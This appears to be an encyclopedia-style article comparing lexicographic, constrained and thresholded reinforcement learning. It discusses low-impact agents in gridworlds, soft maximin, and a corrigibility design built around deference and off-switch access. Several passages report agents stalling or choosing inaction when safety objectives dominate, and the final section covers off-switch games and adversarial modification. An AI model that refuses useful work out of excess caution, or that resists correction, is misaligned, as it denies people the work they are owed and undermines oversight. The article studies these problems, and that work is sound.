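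GridNav is a large grid with a goal region and unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. LDQN was the safest of the six agents but earned no reward. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and the value-at-risk agent were about equally safe. Of these four, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, the value-at-risk agent earned a fairly high reward, and RCPO earned little. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

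LDQN's result may be correct under strict priority. Because of the random pushes, any route past an unsafe square carries some risk, so an agent that puts cost first should stay away from such squares even if it never reaches the goal. The result could also come from a failure of learning, and the reported results do not distinguish the two explanations. Either way, an owner who wanted the agent to reach the goal would have done better with LA2C or with a limit slightly above the lowest attainable cost.

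In the third environment, Intersection, the agent must drive a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every agent collided about as often as one that acted at random. LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward of the six. Skalse and colleagues interpret this as graceful failure, since the lexicographic agents still optimised the second objective when the first proved too difficult. In a real car, this behaviour would be dangerous, and it would probably be better not to drive at all, because the agent has learned to reach its destination but not to avoid collisions.

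Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms generally compare favourably with the alternatives, but their value-based agent was the best of the safer agents in one environment and useless in another. The agents were also solving different problems. A constrained agent may incur any cost up to its limit, so a higher cost than a lexicographic agent's is not necessarily a mistake. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms produce slightly different kinds of policies but consider them similar enough to compare.

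### Choosing a formulation

A CMDP suits an owner with a limit that applies on average, such as a delivery company whose insurance covers 5% of parcels. The insurer sets the limit, good and bad trips can offset each other, and the company would want to know if no policy could stay within the limit. The company must also be willing to let its robots choose actions at random, or accept a harder search for a deterministic policy.

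Strict priority suits a task in which the agent should be as safe as possible and nobody knows how safe that is. Skalse and colleagues also suggest using it to guide learning, with the designer adding hints as lower-ranked rewards. Bad hints then cannot reduce performance on the primary objective, though they could in a weighted sum. If strict priority would stop the agent from doing anything useful, as it may have in GridNav, slack is the natural next choice. Ranked thresholds suit an owner who has several target levels and knows which to abandon first if they conflict.

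An owner who cannot yet state any of these preferences may want to see the available trade-offs first. In 2025, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues introduced Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, which finds a Pareto front by solving a sequence of constrained single-objective problems. The owner then chooses from the resulting policies.

Some tasks need both ranked objectives and separate constraints. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) uses a topological MDP, in which a graph records which objectives constrain which others. The problem is lexicographic if the graph is a chain, where each objective constrains those after it, and a CMDP if the graph is a fan, where every constraint applies directly to one main objective. A designer could also combine the two, for example by imposing separate limits on noise and emissions while ranking safety, time and comfort.

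## Use in agents meant to avoid side effects

The formulations compared so far assume that the designer has written down every objective that matters. A delivery robot rewarded only for intact parcels and short trips has no reason to close a door behind it or steer around a vase if that takes an extra second. Researchers call the open door or broken vase a side effect. Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so some designers add one general objective of changing the surroundings as little as possible. *Low impact* illustrates this aim with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep refilling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and change little else.

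Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe avoiding side effects as learning with two objectives, a primary objective for the task and a safety objective for everything unrelated to the task. The designer then needs a measure of impact, an order for the two objectives and usually a threshold.

### The case for separate objectives

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, examine ethical, legal and safety frameworks that others had proposed for constraining AI systems. All of these frameworks require decisions to account for several factors that may conflict. The paper shows that each framework can be written as a utility function, but argues that maximising the expected value of a single score supports such decisions poorly. It recommends a separate utility for each factor and a non-linear rule for choosing actions, such as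 a thresholded order.

With a weighted sum, the designer would have to decide how much task reward makup for a given amount of damage. This weight is especially hard to choose for a general measure of impact, because it also applies to damage that the designer has not thought of.

The same group later defended vector rewards on broader grounds. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had argued that maximising reward is enough to explain every aspect of natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew and Foale (2021) replied that the reward in this hypothesis is a single number, and that a model of intelligence should represent several objectives explicitly.

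### Impact as a difference in potential

In their 2021 paper on low-impact agents, Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and Bignold measure impact with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that describes the condition of the surroundings in state $s$. For example, $\Phi$ could be 0 while all the doors are closed and −1 while any door is open. The impact reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in potential:

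$$r_A = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Opening a door earns −1 and closing it again earns +1. Over an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total penalty therefore depends only on the difference between the initial and final states of the agent's surroundings. A change adds nothing to the total if the agent reverses it, but a broken bottle still counts because the agent can't repair it.

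Simpler rules lack this property. An agent penalized only for opening doors would have no reason to close them, and an agent rewarded only for closing them could open and close the same door forever. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proves a similar result for penalties based on a distance between states. The size of these penalties depends only on the agent's final impact.

With discounting, the cancellation is no longer exact. At $\gamma = 0.99$, opening a door and closing it two steps later gives −1 + 0.98 = −0.02. Using $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead makes the intermediate terms cancel again.

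The potential also makes past rewards easier to track. In the toll example, the agent had to include its remaining budget in the state. Here the agent can compute its impact so far, $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0)$, from the starting and current states, but it still has to add this amount to the Q-value before filtering. Suppose the threshold is −0.1 and the agent has just opened a door and walked through it, for an impact of −1. From that point on, leaving the door open is worth 0 and closing it is worth +1, so both pass, and the agent leaves it open to save time. If the agent adds the earlier −1, the totals are −1 and 0, and only closing the door passes. The agent also has to store unclipped Q-values, because clipping them at −0.1 would erase the +1 for closing the door.

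A potential, however, ignores temporary harm, so a freezer door left open all night is not counted if the agent closes it in the morning. It also penalizes the agent for changes that others make. If a customer puts a bottle on the floor, $\Phi$ falls, and the agent is rewarded for removing it even if the customer wanted it there. A plain difference in potential does not measure the counterfactual effect of the agent's own actions, meaning the difference from what would have happened without them. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, say that a low-impact system must evaluate this effect.

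### The four gridworlds

Vamplew and colleagues tested their agents on four small gridworlds. In each one, the agent receives a task reward and an impact reward. The experimenters also calculate a score hidden from the agent, which is the task reward minus a large penalty for lasting damage. This score represents what the designer really wants. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) later reused the same gridworlds in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*.

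In the two bottle worlds, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five cells. It earns 25 per bottle delivered and loses 1 per time step. It can carry both at once, but then it drops one with probability 0.1 on each of the three middle cells. The agent can pick up a dropped bottle in Unbreakable Bottles, but in Breakable Bottles the bottle smashes, the agent needs a replacement, and the hidden score falls by 50.

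In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On the longer route, the agent pushes the box left, which it can undo. The hidden penalty is 25 for each wall the box touches at the end.

In Doors, the agent can reach a goal worth 50 by going straight through two doors or by taking a longer corridor around them. Each door left open subtracts 10 from the hidden score.

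The reward rules determine the value of each route:

| Gridworld | Route | Task reward | Final impact | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbreakable Bottles | Two bottles at once | 43.7 | 0 | 43.7 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | One at a time | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Breakable Bottles | Two bottles at once | 41.6 | −0.27 | 28 |
| Breakable Bottles | One at a time | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Sokoban | Box into the corner | 46 | −1 | −4 |
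| Sokoban | Box aside, then back | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Doors | Through, doors left open | 45 | −1 | 25 |
| Doors | Through, doors closed again | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Doors | Around the corridor | 41 | 0 | 41 |

The bottle figures are averages. In Breakable Bottles, the chance of dropping a bottle is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, and the averages are based on the assumption that the agent then fetches a replacement on a second trip.

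The two bottle worlds distinguish low-impact agents from merely cautious ones. An agent should carry two bottles at once in the first world, where it can pick up what it drops, but not in the second, where it cannot. An agent that always carried one at a time would do no damage in either world, but would score about 8 points less than it could in the first.

*MO-Gymnasium's Breakable-Bottles* documents a public version of both bottle worlds. This version splits the task reward into a time penalty and a delivery reward, so the agent has three objectives instead of two.

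### Where the designer puts the threshold

An agent can apply a threshold to impact, to the task or to both. With a threshold on impact, it first keeps its impact acceptable and then maximises the task reward. With a threshold on the task, it first does the task well enough and then minimises impact. With both, it tries to reach the two thresholds and then improves the unclipped values. The next table gives the hidden scores the agent would get under these rules if it compared whole routes with exact values.

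| Rule | Unbreakable Bottles | Breakable Bottles | Sokoban | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 43.7 | 28 | −4 | 25 |
| Impact at least −0.1, then task | 43.7 | 36 | 40 | 43 |
| Task at least 40, then impact | 43.7 | 28 | 40 | 41 or 43 |
| Task at least 40, impact at least −0.1, then task | 43.7 | 28 | 40 | 43 |
| Task at least 36, impact at least −0.1, then task | 43.7 | 36 | 40 | 43 |

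An agent that maximizes the unweighted sum of the two rewards makes the same choices as one that maximizes the task reward alone, because a single unit of impact is too small to outweigh the time saved.

Smith and colleagues tested an agent that used the unweighted sum and an agent with a threshold on impact. In each of 100 trials, each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100. The unweighted-sum agent's average hidden scores after learning were 43.7, 27.4, −4 and 25, in the order of the table. The impact-threshold agent scored 43.6, 36, 40 and 43. Both sets of scores are close to the calculated values, and the impact-threshold agent finds the best route in all four worlds.

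In Breakable Bottles, no safe route earns a task reward of 40, so the order of the two thresholds matters. An agent that ranks the task first accepts broken bottles, while one that ranks impact first carries one bottle at a time and earns a reward of 36.

When the only threshold is on the task, filtering state by state gives the agent no reason to finish, as in the first maze. In Doors, an agent one move from the goal can waste a move without doing damage, and the task value stays well above 40. The rule with both thresholds avoids this problem by going back to the unclipped task reward to break ties.

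### What the order implies

All four gridworlds offer some route with no lasting impact, which makes ranking impact first look safer than it is. Suppose the bottles are breakable and the agent also drops a single bottle with probability 0.01 per middle cell. Carrying two bottles one at a time now breaks about 0.06 bottles on average. The agent's behaviour depends entirely on the order:

- If avoiding impact has strict priority, the agent never delivers anything, because doing nothing breaks no bottles.
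- If the task has strict priority, it carries two at once and breaks more than a quarter of a bottle on average to save a return trip.
- With a threshold of −0.1 on impact, it makes two careful trips.

More safety objectives make inaction more likely. In their workshop paper, Smith and colleagues argue that if a system judges its actions by dozens of objectives, nearly every action will look harmful on at least one, so the system will usually choose "no action". If an action has a 10% chance of harming each of 30 independent objectives, the chance that it harms none is about 4%.

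Ranking the task first is no more reliable as a default. In Sokoban, it leads the agent to make an irreversible change to the box to save six moves. One remedy is to allow some slack on the task, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do. If slack is measured over whole routes, a slack of 2 would be enough for the agent to close the doors, but Sokoban needs a slack of 6.

An impact threshold has to fit the scale on which the designer measures impact. When Smith and colleagues divided the impact reward by 10 and left the threshold unchanged, the agent left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner, because each now reduced the impact reward by only 0.1. These results put the threshold between about −0.27, which the agent rejected in Breakable Bottles, and −0.1, which it accepted in Doors. A designer who underestimates the harm by a factor of ten therefore gets an agent that behaves as if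 impact did not matter.

By contrast, multiplying the task reward by anything from 0.01 to 100 left the impact-threshold agent's final scores essentially unchanged in all four worlds. This follows from the method, because the agent uses the task reward only to rank actions that have already passed the impact filter, and multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change that ranking.

### Stalling during learning

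Thresholded agents can also learn slowly. According to Smith and colleagues, agents in the 2021 experiments sometimes stopped doing anything useful when every action that would finish the task carried too much risk. In Breakable Bottles, an agent that picks up a second bottle while exploring is in this position. It cannot put the bottle down, and walking to the destination has an expected impact of −0.27. No action that makes progress meets the threshold, so the filter selects the least harmful action, and the agent stays where it is.

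As exploration decreases, the agent stops picking up the second bottle and no longer gets stuck. In some of Smith and colleagues' runs, the task score stalled at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around episode 4,000. Getting stuck is separate from the problem with noisy Q-values found in the 2021 experiments, since an agent with exact values would also get stuck.

### Soft maximin

A maximin rule maximises whichever objective is doing worst. Smith and colleagues propose a softer rule with no threshold, in which losses count for more than gains. Their most successful version, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), transforms the Q-value $x$ of each objective and adds the results:

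$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A loss of 1 scores −1.7, a loss of 2 scores −6.4 and a loss of 5 scores −147, while a gain of 45 scores only 3.8. In Doors, leaving the doors open scores ln 46 − 1.72 ≈ 2.11. Going around scores ln 42 ≈ 3.74 and closing the doors scores ln 44 ≈ 3.78, so the agent closes them.

A large enough task reward can still outweigh impact. The agent accepts one unit of final impact if doing so multiplies the task reward plus 1 by more than about 5.6. The safe route has a reward of 43, so leaving the doors open would need a reward of more than about 244. A threshold does not allow this trade-off, which is an advantage if the harm is a death but a disadvantage if the harm is an open door and the task is urgent.

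The table shows the average hidden score over the 5,000 learning episodes, including mistakes made while exploring.

| Gridworld | Weighted sum | Threshold on impact | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Breakable Bottles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

SFELLA did better than the thresholded agent during learning in three of the four worlds. The gap was widest in Breakable Bottles, where the thresholded agent tends to stall. After learning, the two did equally well in those three worlds.

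The exception is Sokoban, where SFELLA averaged only 4.4 after learning, compared with 40 for the threshold. An average of 4.4 would result if 19 of the 100 trials ended with the safe route and 81 with the box in the corner. With exact values, the formula scores the safe route at 3.71 and the alternative at 2.13, so the agent probably failed to learn the values it needed. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact reward by 10, SFELLA also reached 40.

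SFELLA's smooth function was expected to cope better with changes of scale, but the results were mixed. When the impact reward was divided by 10, SFELLA still closed the doors, while the thresholded agent left them open. But SFELLA was more sensitive to the scale of the task reward. In Unbreakable Bottles, its final score fell from 43.6 to 33.2 when the task reward was 100 times larger.

To find out why SFELLA learned faster, Smith and colleagues rounded the Q-values before transforming them, which turns the smooth curve into steps. In Breakable Bottles, rounding impact to the nearest whole number reduced the average score during learning from about 6.6 to 4.1, and rounding to the nearest hundred reduced it to 1.4. This supports their explanation that a smooth function lets the agent respond to small improvements on both objectives from the start. However, the test does not reproduce a threshold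 exactly, because they tuned the threshold but not the positions of the steps.

Another of their functions failed because it assumes that impact is never above zero, which doesn't hold when impact is measured with a potential. The function squares the impact value and makes it negative. Closing a door earns +1, which the function turns into −1, the same value it gives for opening one. The agent therefore left the doors open and scored 25.

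### Corrigibility through weight gaps

A more recent proposal ranks low impact among other safety objectives. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims at corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an agent or switch it off. The design replaces one reward with five utility functions, or heads:

1. deferring to humans
2. preserving their access to the off switch
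3. telling the truth
4. having low impact
5. doing the task, for a bounded reward

The low-impact head extends attainable utility preservation, which aims to keep the agent able to achieve other goals while it pursues its own. The head therefore measures something broader than whether particular doors are closed.

The design adds up the five heads and enforces their order with large gaps between the weights, as in the large-weight construction described earlier, instead of filtering actions by their values. Bounding the task reward limits how much the agent can gain on lower-ranked heads, but the designer still has to decide how large a loss on a higher-ranked head must be to matter.

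The weights grow quickly with each added rank. Suppose each head ranges from 0 to 1 and losses below 0.01 can be ignored. If the task has a weight of 1, low impact needs a weight of 100, truthfulness 10,100, access to the switch about 1 million and deference about 103 million. An error of 0.001 in the deference head would then change the total by about 103,000, ten times the full range of the truthfulness head. When two actions are equally deferential, such an error could determine which one is chosen, regardless of how truthful they are. A filter with a small tolerance would avoid this.

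Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, which models an agent that can either act or defer to a human who can switch it off. Nayebi also proves a result for agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. If each head has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the planner is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, the probability of violating any safety property stays bounded, and the agent still brings a net benefit to humans. The low-impact head ranks above the task, as in the impact-threshold agent, so the agent's usefulness depends on how that head scores small, ordinary changes.

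These guarantees apply to the agent as designed. If an adversary can modify it, Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. However, a randomised algorithm can certify safety over a fixed number of steps in polynomial time.
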